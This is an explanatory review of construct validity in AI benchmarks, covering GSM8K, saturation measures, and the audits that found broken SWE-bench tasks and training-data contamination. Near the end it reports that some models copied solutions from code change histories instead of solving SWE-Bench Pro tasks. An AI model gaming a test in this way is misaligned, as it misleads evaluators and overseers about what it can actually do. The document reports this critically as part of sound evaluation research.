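# Whether AI benchmark scores show real-world capability

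## What construct validity means and why benchmarks are said to lack it

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for scoring a model's answers. Researchers run a model on every item, apply the rule and report a number, usually the share of correct answers. Because everyone uses the same items, people can compare systems that different groups built. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, traces the convention to the late 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA adopted it. Benchmarks are now the standard way to measure large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots.

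Most readers of a benchmark score care about the ability it is meant to measure rather than the test items. Kearns observes that users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics, since that decides whether it can file taxes, price insurance or teach children. Mathematical ability is a construct, which is an abstract ability or property that benchmark makers hope to measure but nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. Critics have argued since 2021 that many AI benchmarks have little construct validity. The dispute also matters outside research, because the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators of a model's systemic risk, as Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning*.

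### From school word problems to "reasoning"

GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, illustrates how many inferences it takes to get from a score to a claim about capability. The AI company OpenAI released it in 2021 with the paper *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues). It contains about 8,500 word problems written by people, roughly 7,500 for training models and 1,000 for testing them. In one problem, reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the solver must find the total (72). The problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and require nothing beyond early algebra. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them.

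In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) trace the steps from a construct to a claim about it. The construct here is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to answer short word problems. The scoring rule is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it equals the reference answer. Somebody then uses the resulting score to make a claim about the construct.

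Each link between the test score and mathematical reasoning is imperfect. Problems with numerical answers don't test proofs. Exact-match scoring checks only the final answer, and Cobbe and colleagues, who used the same check to label solutions for training, acknowledge that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Test conditions also affect what the scores measure. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator, whereas *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* did not, so arithmetic errors affect its scores more. One of the original experiments does support the "reasoning" interpretation. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to output only the final answer, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. The written steps evidently helped, although the drop does not show that they were sound.

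Psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did. By the time Cronbach and Meehl published *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), a committee of the American Psychological Association had spent four years studying what to investigate before publishing a test. The committee distinguished predictive, concurrent, content and construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl explain that to establish the first two, an investigator gives people the test, independently measures an outcome of interest (the criterion) in the same people, and computes the correlation. No single outcome can serve as the criterion for personality or reasoning, so the investigator has to build a case from indirect evidence. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick later rejected the division into separate types and combined them, along with the social consequences of using a test, into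 one broad theory of construct validity.

On this view, validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, so the same score can be valid for one claim and invalid for another. Salaudeen and colleagues quote Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." For example, a score of 95% on GSM8K is good evidence that a model solves problems like those in the benchmark, but much weaker evidence that it reasons well, because reasoning includes a great deal that the benchmark doesn't test.

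Each kind of validity calls for a different sort of evidence for closing that gap. Content validity is whether the items cover the important parts of the construct, which here means whether short arithmetic stories cover multi-step mathematical reasoning. Convergent validity is whether tests of the same construct agree, so models that do well on GSM8K should do well on other tests of mathematical reasoning. Discriminant validity is whether tests of different constructs agree less than tests of the same one, so GSM8K scores should follow other mathematics scores more closely than they follow scores on, say, historical facts. On this point, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite the troubling finding that some results on mathematics benchmarks correlate with how often particular numbers occur in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning. Predictive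 validity is whether a score predicts an outcome outside the test, such as how many mistakes a model makes when it tutors a pupil.

### The museum of everything

In 2021 Raji, Bender and colleagues used these ideas to criticize the most prestigious benchmarks of the day in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a 1974 Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. After walking through its rooms, he opens a door labelled "Everything Else", which leads outside. Raji and colleagues find it just as absurd for a finite dataset to stand for "visual understanding" or "language understanding".

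Their argument starts with the shared tests of the 1980s, which covered narrow jobs such as transcribing speech or translating text, so anyone could ask whether the test resembled the job. Later benchmarks kept the format but were no longer tied to a specific job. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, became a measure of object recognition in general, and its creators described it as the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of "the image world". GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a suite of English-language tasks, was used the same way for language.

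ImageNet's creators took its categories from twelve branches of WordNet, a hierarchy of English words from another field, and the results ranged from particular dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". GLUE's creators informally surveyed colleagues, collected 30 proposals and filtered them largely on practical grounds, namely licensing, awkward formats and whether current systems still had room to improve. No theory of language guided the selection. The suite barely covered negation or pragmatics (how context shapes meaning), and it mixed knowledge of language with knowledge of the world, which has no natural boundary.

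Raji and colleagues also point to limits in the data. About 45% of the images in the 2011 version of ImageNet came from the United States, and only around 1% each from China and India. Objects tend to be in the centre of the frame, which is rare in real life. Image searches in Hindi would have returned quite different pictures of a wedding, and even of spice. GLUE tests only English, though its name refers to general language understanding.

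Critics also object to how people use the scores. Leaderboards encourage work on small gains against a fixed target, and averages hide how much those gains matter. Raji and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, in which 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms are safe to eat. Companies also use the scores in marketing. In 2021 Microsoft called its model's above-human result on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, a milestone toward general AI.

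The museum comparison supports this argument less than it seems to, because every test is finite. A test of a hundred words can estimate a person's vocabulary quite well if the words are drawn at random from a dictionary. ImageNet and GLUE had no equivalent of that dictionary, which would be an account of what vision or language understanding consists of, from which to draw a fair sample. This is a serious objection about content validity, but it shows only that a high score cannot establish whether a system has the general ability.

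Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks for concrete tasks in a stated context and study broader abilities by other means, rather than add more tasks to general benchmarks. Researchers could build test suites that vary one feature at a time, audit systems for harm to particular groups, and analyse errors that an average score would hide. They could also remove components of a system to see what each contributes, or measure properties other than its answers, such as energy use.

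### Repairing the task benchmark

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agreed with much of this criticism and wanted to fix the benchmarks. The best systems had reached the ceiling of the popular language benchmarks, a state known as saturation, but still failed simple tests of the skills those benchmarks were meant to measure. Bowman and Dahl distinguished a task, which is a language skill in a given input-output format, from a benchmark, which tests the task with particular texts and a particular metric. For example, answering multiple-choice questions about a passage is a task, and a set of such questions about English personal stories, scored by accuracy, is a benchmark.

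"What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?" (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) sets four criteria for benchmarks. The first is validity, which means that a better score should be strong evidence that a system is better at the task. The items must therefore reflect the full range of language in the domain, test all the relevant behaviours, and contain no accidental clues that let a weak system score well.

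A benchmark's labels must also be correct, and its designers need to decide how to handle ambiguous items. For example, people disagree about whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". If the benchmark scores answers against the majority label, a model that has learned to predict that label can outscore any individual person, who is only reporting their own judgement, and so the model looks superhuman.

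A benchmark also needs statistical power, meaning enough items to detect differences that matter. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 81% cuts the error rate from 20% to 19%, a relative improvement of 5%, and a few thousand difficult items are usually enough to detect it. A rise from 98% to 98.1% is also a 5% relative improvement, since the error rate falls from 2% to 1.9%, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as much data. Bowman and Dahl estimate that half a million items with ten annotations each would cost more than a million dollars.

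Finally, a benchmark should not reward harmful social bias. The paper identifies no robust way to remove bias from the data, so it recommends separate bias tests alongside the main score.

A popular remedy at the time was to make benchmarks harder by filtering their questions. Annotators wrote questions, a reference model answered them, and only the questions it got wrong entered the test. Bowman and Dahl consider this neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. Filtering can remove questions that test skills the task requires, because the reference model already has those skills. It also favours new models that are merely different from the reference model, because the questions that would have exposed their mistakes were left out. Bowman (2021) points out in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that any model that makes errors would score zero on a test made of those errors, as would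 a careful human whose judgements sometimes differ from the majority's.

The two camps agree on a good deal, and Raji and colleagues even quote Bowman and Dahl's admission that they know of no simple test for whether a benchmark is valid. They disagree about measuring broad abilities. Bowman and Dahl still want to measure fairly general language skills, each within a stated task and domain, and they expect better data collection to help. Raji and colleagues think trying to do so is a mistake. The disagreement seems to depend on whether anyone can list what a broad skill consists of. Bowman and Dahl say a test of reading Wikipedia paragraphs should cover every skill that such reading requires, yet they doubt that suitable inventories of skills exist for most language tasks. Without an inventory, designers can use their validity criterion as a guide but can't use it to certify a result, so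 Bowman and Dahl concede a fair part of the case against them. However, the systematic test suites that Raji and colleagues recommend need much the same inventory.

### Low scores need interpreting too

Distrust of high scores can also lead to errors. Bowman uses the term "underclaiming" for scholarly claims that imply the best systems are less capable than they are. His main example is a 2017 study that added distracting text to SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The best system in that study scored 81 on the original questions but 39 and 50 on two altered sets. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 and 77 on those sets, roughly halving the errors, but papers kept citing the 2017 failure as if it described current systems.

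The lag was common. Bowman sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained language models. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five looked only at BERT, released in 2018. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model of very similar design, reached 96%. A reader who combined the latest successes with the latest published weaknesses would have mixed two generations of models. This distortion gets worse as models improve faster.

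Bowman accepts that hype does harm, but he worries that a company whose system plainly works will stop listening to researchers who deny it, including when they warn about bias. He also worries that society will prepare badly for capabilities that experts have played down. He therefore asks anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it.

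His reply does not answer the objection of Raji and colleagues, who dispute what success proves. But it extends the demand for validity to failure. A model may miss a GSM8K item because it misread the problem, made an arithmetic error or put its answer in the wrong format. Concluding that a model cannot reason is also an interpretation of its score, and needs the same kind of evidence as concluding that it reasons well.

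### Turning the critique into a procedure

Wallach and colleagues adapt a four-level scheme that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier devised for concepts such as democracy. The first level, the background concept, is the loose set of meanings that people attach to a phrase like "mathematical reasoning". The second, the systematized concept, is one explicit definition chosen from that set, including which observable things count as signs of it. The third level is the measurement instruments (items, scoring rules, ways of averaging), and the fourth is the measurements. Researchers define the concept, build the instruments and apply them to produce measurements. They then check validity, and revise the definition or the instrument where the check fails.

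Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers tend to go from a loosely defined concept to a benchmark without first saying precisely what the concept means. Two benchmarks that seem to cover the same subject can therefore measure different things. The paper for MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, refers to problem-solving abilities, while the FrontierMath paper refers to AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. For GSM8K, researchers would first have to decide whether reasoning means reaching the right number or reaching it by sound steps. If the steps count, exact-match scoring is the wrong instrument, however good the questions are, because it checks only the final answer. Mathematics teachers could join that debate without reading code, which Wallach and colleagues claim is one benefit of keeping definitions separate from instruments.

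They respond to the objection that current evaluations "kind of work" by saying that this is no longer enough once systems enter real use. They concede that adopting the scheme will take a lot of effort. They also admit that nobody has a definitive answer to how much validity is enough, and say only that higher stakes call for more evidence. The procedure leaves that judgement to the people involved and makes it visible.

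Salaudeen and colleagues start with an existing score and a claim that someone wants to base on it. They ask whether the claim is about a criterion, which is something directly measurable such as accuracy on textbook algebra, or about a construct. They then ask whether the benchmark measures what is being claimed and, if not, whether the score supports the claim directly or only through an intermediate construct. A claim needs more evidence the further it is from what was measured.

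Their main example is GPQA, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions at graduate level in biology, physics and chemistry. Take the claim that a high GPQA score shows general reasoning ability. Reasoning is a construct and GPQA accuracy is at best a sign of it, so the claim needs every kind of evidence in the framework:

- On content, experts wrote the questions and do better on them than non-experts, which suggests that the items test real expertise. Three sciences are still a small part of reasoning.
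- On prediction, nobody had tied GPQA scores to later performance on specialised assessments.
- On generality, the format resembles academic exams, but the evidence included no comparison with other question formats or other science tests.
- On the construct itself, no study had compared GPQA scores with other explicit tests of reasoning, and the questions may reward specialised knowledge or memory. The benchmark's makers did compare models with people who could search Google, which partly addresses the worry about knowledge, although time limits muddy the comparison.
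- On consequences, an employer who believed the claim might replace staff with unsuitable technology.

The claim fails for now. A narrower claim, that the model accurately answers multiple-choice questions in these sciences, needs only the evidence on content and generality, and much of that already exists. Salaudeen and colleagues considered only the evidence in GPQA's own paper, so their exercise shows what that paper established more than what could be known.

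Salaudeen and colleagues also depart from Messick. They argue that if scores on olympiad problems reliably predict accuracy on textbook algebra, a person who wants help with textbook algebra can use the scores without any theory of mathematical reasoning. This seems right for a decision close to the evidence. But a claim about reasoning is supposed to hold in situations that nobody has tested, where a correlation alone gives little guidance. It would help to have a map of how constructs relate to one another and to observable results, which Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network. Psychologists have drafted such maps for human intelligence, but Salaudeen and colleagues say there is no explicit one for AI.

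### When nobody has checked

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) make the harshest recent version of this criticism, arguing that the lack of construct validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading, and guilty of overselling claims". They cite Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks, in which a little under half of the papers offered no evidence of construct validity.

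Most of Branford and Kraft's paper is about power. They use the philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of oppression to argue that rich laboratories shape the targets and collect the rewards, while smaller groups must chase scores they had no part in defining. Work on less common languages gets little credit because most popular benchmarks test English. Branford and Kraft want local evaluations for specific uses, repeated over time and under democratic oversight. Much of their argument would hold even if every benchmark were valid, because an excellent test of English would still lead researchers to focus on English.

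They also describe the gaming of benchmarks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, kept the arrangement quiet until it released a model that did well on the benchmark, and had only a verbal agreement not to train on the problems. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, said the company's team had "fudged" the results for its Llama 4 models "a little bit". Such cases are good reason to check particular scores. Branford and Kraft go further and urge scepticism towards claims of human-like reasoning, partly because the people making those claims profit from them. A motive to exaggerate justifies an audit, but it is not evidence about what a benchmark measures.

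The claim that benchmarks lack construct validity treats two different situations as one. In some cases, researchers have checked a benchmark's validity and found a problem, such as mathematics results that track how often numbers appear in training data. In others, nobody has reported checking, and the benchmark may still be valid. Messick's *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) describes validity as a matter of degree that later findings can raise or lower. Those findings may well appear outside the paper that introduced the test, so the lack of a validity section in that paper leaves the question open.

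Anyone who claims that a model reasons still has to provide evidence, and until they do, the claim is unsupported. This is a good part of what Branford and Kraft want to establish. But whether a benchmark is "useless" depends on what it is used for. An engineer can use GSM8K to check whether last week's change broke a model's arithmetic without having a theory of reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues add that changes in design or training that raise scores across several benchmarks also tend to help on new, real-world tasks.

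Kearns also suggests that even if each mathematics benchmark has faults, many of them together should give a better estimate of mathematical ability, as repeated noisy measurements do. This works only if the faults are unrelated. Contamination, the presence of benchmark items or their solutions in a model's training data, can easily make them related. If five mathematics benchmarks had all leaked into the same training data, their scores could agree closely and all be too high.

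## What reviews and audits of benchmarks found

The critics of 2021 argued from a few famous examples, but researchers have since examined many benchmarks to see which faults occur and how often. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues collected about 110 critical studies from 2014 to 2024 and sorted the complaints into nine groups, including poor documentation, weak construct validity and gaming. They found the studies by following citations from the 2021 paper by Raji and colleagues. This is a good way to collect criticism, but it can't show how common any fault is, because they would have left out a study that found nothing wrong with a benchmark.

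### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues tried to measure how common the faults are. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, none later than 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out papers that did not fit, which left 522. A team of 29 experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

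Most of the papers (78.2%) define the construct. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, as with "harmlessness", which people understand in different ways. That leaves about 41% of the benchmarks with a widely accepted definition. A contested definition is a minor fault compared with having none, since readers can at least see which meaning the paper uses.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-English request into a working database query. More of them, 28.5%, used only artificial tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. Many also reused material, with 42.6% taking at least some items from earlier benchmarks and 38.2% using human exams or other existing sources. The makers of 12.3% of the benchmarks chose their items purely because the data was easy to get, and another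 27.0% did so in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will cope with larger numbers.

Of the papers reviewed, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Readers of the rest have little way to tell whether a two-point lead is more than luck. Just over half (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, but the reviewers used a generous standard, accepting even an argument that the design captured users' intentions better than earlier tests. Fewer papers compared the benchmark with others of its kind (35.2%), with human performance (32.4%) or with a more realistic setting (31.2%).

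The search would have missed papers whose abstracts used "test suite" instead of "benchmark", as well as benchmarks that companies publish only on their own websites, some of which are among the most quoted. The coding also involved judgement. Two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that means agreeing about 76% of the time. Errors of this size could move a result by several percentage points, but they could hardly hide it if most papers used proper statistics.

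Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the ability they want to measure, avoid measuring other abilities along with it, choose items that represent the whole task, and acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse the models' errors, and argue explicitly that the benchmark is valid. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid by these standards as a test of school mathematics.

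The review mostly assesses what researchers wrote about their benchmarks. A benchmark described in a careful paper can still contain faulty items, and finding them requires checking the items themselves.

### Measuring saturation

A benchmark can also become less useful after its release, through saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied this in 60 text-only benchmarks, chosen mainly from AI companies' reports and widely cited papers. For each benchmark, they tested whether the gap between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard was larger than chance would produce.

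Chance matters because a benchmark is only a sample of possible items, and a slightly different sample would give slightly different scores. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. If the first and fifth models answer shares s₁ and s₅ of the items correctly, the standard error of the gap between them is

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

where m stands for the number of items. Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap by this standard error to get R, and define the saturation index as exp(−R²). When the two models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index falls quickly towards 0. Values from 0.7 count as high and values from 0.9 as very high, while anything below 0.01 is very low.

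The result depends heavily on m. Akhtar and colleagues do not use the actual number of items by default. They use its square root, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have tiny standard errors and almost never appear saturated. Suppose the best model scores 81% on a 500-item benchmark and the fifth scores 75%:

| Value of m | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Category |
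|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (item count ignored) | 58.4 points | 0.10 | 0.99 | Very high |
| 22.4 (square root, the default) | 12.4 points | 0.49 | 0.79 | High |
| 500 (full count) | 2.6 points | 2.30 | 0.005 | Very low |

With all 500 items counted, the six-point gap is more than twice its standard error, which would normally be accepted as a real difference. The default treats them as about 22 items and classes the benchmark as highly saturated.

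When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full count, the ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated changed little (the correlation was 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. There is a case for caution about small gaps, since leaderboards often mix results from different test set-ups, and adding items does not remove that noise. But it's not clear why the square root would be the right correction. The index seems more trustworthy for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

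By the default measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. Using the full count could only reduce that number, because it can only lower a benchmark's index. The index measures just one part of saturation, how close the top scores are to each other. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark with five models tied at 30% would look as saturated as one with five tied at 98%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and call the tie at 30% stagnation, because a new kind of model may well break it.

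Akhtar and colleagues also looked for causes of saturation. High saturation was somewhat more common among benchmarks over five years old (54.5%) than among those from the past two years (42.9%), but the age trend in this raw comparison was not statistically significant. In a regression that accounted for other properties of the benchmarks, age had a more consistent effect, as did the number of items. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, though partly because the index formula gives a lower value when there are more items. Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping the test questions private does not prevent saturation, but only four of their benchmarks had private test sets, too few to support much of a conclusion either way.

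### When a high score means mastery

Akhtar and colleagues point out that when the best models saturate a valid benchmark, all scoring near its ceiling, they may simply have mastered the task. Similarly, nearly every adult would get full marks on a test of single-digit addition. The test would no longer rank people, but it would still show that they can add.

This can happen quickly, even when the designers try to prevent it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts in dozens of academic subjects. One question is how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports. Contributors first had to try their questions on several leading models, and only questions that the models failed went on to human reviewers. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this step.

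In January 2025 the best model on the full set, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.0%. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and reported a score of 74.2% for it in *Claude Fable 5.2*. The two figures are not fully comparable because Anthropic's model had tools, whereas Phan and colleagues used a standard prompt that asked for reasoning and then an answer. Phan and colleagues also acknowledge that the low starting point was partly a result of the filtering. They warned against reading much into small gains near zero, but a rise from 8% to 74% in under two years is much larger than the gains they meant.

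Phan and colleagues stated in advance that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended academic questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself show that a model can do research on its own. They also thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Stating the interpretation before the scores arrive is good practice, because nobody can then accuse the designers of changing it to suit the results.

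Scores can also plateau because of faulty test questions. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, a model that knows the subject perfectly will score about 90%. On a leaderboard, that score looks much like the score of a model that has mastered nine-tenths of the material. Reviewers can tell the two apart only by examining the questions that the best models still fail.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

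OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified, which for a time was the standard test of AI programming. The original SWE-bench came out in 2023 and uses real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code from before a bug was fixed, along with the written report of the problem, and has to change the code. It succeeds if the changed code passes all of a set of hidden tests. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, while others check that the change has not broken anything else.

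Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks. It published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. The remaining error rate seemed low at first. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) inspected 40 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved, judged 14 of them invalid, and estimated from this that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed. They noted that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks within an hour, and concluded that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects without help.

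By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that was not in the problem description. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

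The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model found difficult, where flaws are most likely to turn up. The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, which is still well above Brand and Denain's estimate. If nobody could pass them except by luck or prior knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models were already at 81%, so the plateau was probably due more to flawed tests than to the models' limits.

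One flawed task comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user had complained that a companion program, which draws diagrams of code, ignored "type hints", the notes programmers add to show what kind of data a variable holds. The developer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the project's tests import that function by name. That name does not appear in the problem report. If a model solves the problem correctly but gives its function a different name, the tests crash before they check anything, and the model fails.

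The developer's tests were fine for checking one particular change and became unfair only when the benchmark applied them to other solutions. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original change dealt with three separate problems and its tests covered all three, but the benchmark's description included only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and failed the tests for the other two.

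### How contamination raises scores

A model that has seen the original fix can easily guess the name `get_annotation`. The projects in SWE-bench are public, and companies train their models on public code. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a setting called `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included a statement that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1 or 4.2.

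OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task and had it question a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get details that a model could know only from having seen the task. Another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. All three models that GPT-5 questioned reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact code change for a Django task from only the task's ID number.

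This is convincing evidence that each model was trained on some of the material, but much weaker evidence of how far contamination raised the scores, since a model may have memorized a task it could have solved anyway. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had been trained on, but it did not say how many points this added. It concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure during training. That is plausible for the last few points, where most of the remaining tasks were flawed and inside knowledge helped most, but it doesn't mean that the earlier rise came mainly from memorization.

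Other methods try to measure the effect on scores directly. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites research by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on two older programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Models did better on the items that most resembled their training data than on those that resembled it least, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Some of this may be because common problems are also easier. A cleaner method is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. Bean and colleagues report that performance dropped significantly when researchers did this for GSM8K, probably because models had seen some of the original questions. The comparison works only if the new questions are no harder than the originals.

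### The replacement had problems too

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and advised other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. The public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI had found some contamination in this benchmark too, but less than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete solution.

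In July 2026, five months after recommending SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI reported a similar audit of it in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined these by running the tests and studying failed attempts, and a researcher who reviewed the agents' findings judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. In a separate check, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, which put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

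Some of these flaws lower scores, while others raise them. Overly strict tests lower scores by rejecting good solutions, and prompts that mislead the model or leave out requirements lower them by causing it to build the wrong thing. Tests that check too little raise scores because incomplete solutions can pass. The audit of SWE-bench Verified was unlikely to find many such cases, since it looked only at tasks that a model often failed.

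Scores can also rise when a model finds the answer during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories instead of solving the tasks.

The scores suggest that both effects were at work. The best result on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored above 70%. Lenient tests, which the engineers most often named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, explain part of the excess. But even if models passed every one of those tasks, the other tasks that the engineers judged broken would limit the score to about 75%. The remaining five points must have other sources, such as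 lucky guesses, memory, copied solutions, or tasks that were less broken than the engineers thought.

The errors do not necessarily cancel out. A model has an advantage on strict tests if it has memorized more of the original code, and it benefits from lenient tests if it writes careless patches. Either kind of model can move up the leaderboard without being better at programming.

Other researchers could correct for this by rescoring the models without the broken tasks, but Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit. He proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail that includes the results of any review, the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked answers, and, where part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, a second score on the sound items.

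OpenAI's preferred solution is to have experts write new tasks privately, which helps keep the answers out of training data but makes outside audits much harder. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 73.1% on an internal programming benchmark without describing the tasks or how it had checked them. Ganhotra notes that nobody outside the company can verify that score.

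## What patterns across many benchmarks and models show

OpenAI's audits found faults by examining individual items. Researchers can also learn from scores alone if they have results for many models on many benchmarks. Psychologists have done this with people for more than a century. They give people many tests, see which scores rise and fall together, and infer what the tests have in common. This is the central method of psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, and researchers now apply it to AI models.

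The multitrait-multimethod comparison, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959, checks convergent and discriminant validity together. Suppose researchers test models on reasoning and knowledge, using a multiple-choice test and a written-answer test for each. If the tests measure what they are named for, the two reasoning tests should rank models similarly, and more similarly than the two multiple-choice tests do. If the two multiple-choice tests give the most similar rankings, the scores depend heavily on the format.

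### Estimating ability from right and wrong answers

Item response theory works with answers to individual items. Its simplest version, the one-parameter model, gives each model an ability and each item a difficulty, both on the same scale:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2. For a model with an ability of 2, the chances are 88% and 50%. Researchers start with only a grid of right and wrong answers and use software to estimate the abilities and difficulties that best fit it.

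The formula can also help show whether two benchmarks measure different things. Researchers hide some of the answers and predict them twice, first using one ability score per model for both benchmarks, then using a separate score for each benchmark. If the separate scores don't improve the predictions, the answers are no evidence that the benchmarks measure different abilities.

### Labels that fail to separate

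Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both ideas to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks tested capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 tested safety, such as whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Benchmark makers described similar aims in different words, so the researchers sorted the benchmarks under eleven broad labels. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the best model from the middling ones and four whose rankings seemed to depend on how models formatted their answers. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

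Scores on reasoning benchmarks often agreed with scores on knowledge benchmarks as strongly as they agreed with each other, so the two kinds could not be told apart. Desai and colleagues found the same when they predicted individual answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, using a separate ability for each benchmark instead of a shared one improved predictions by an average of 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks.

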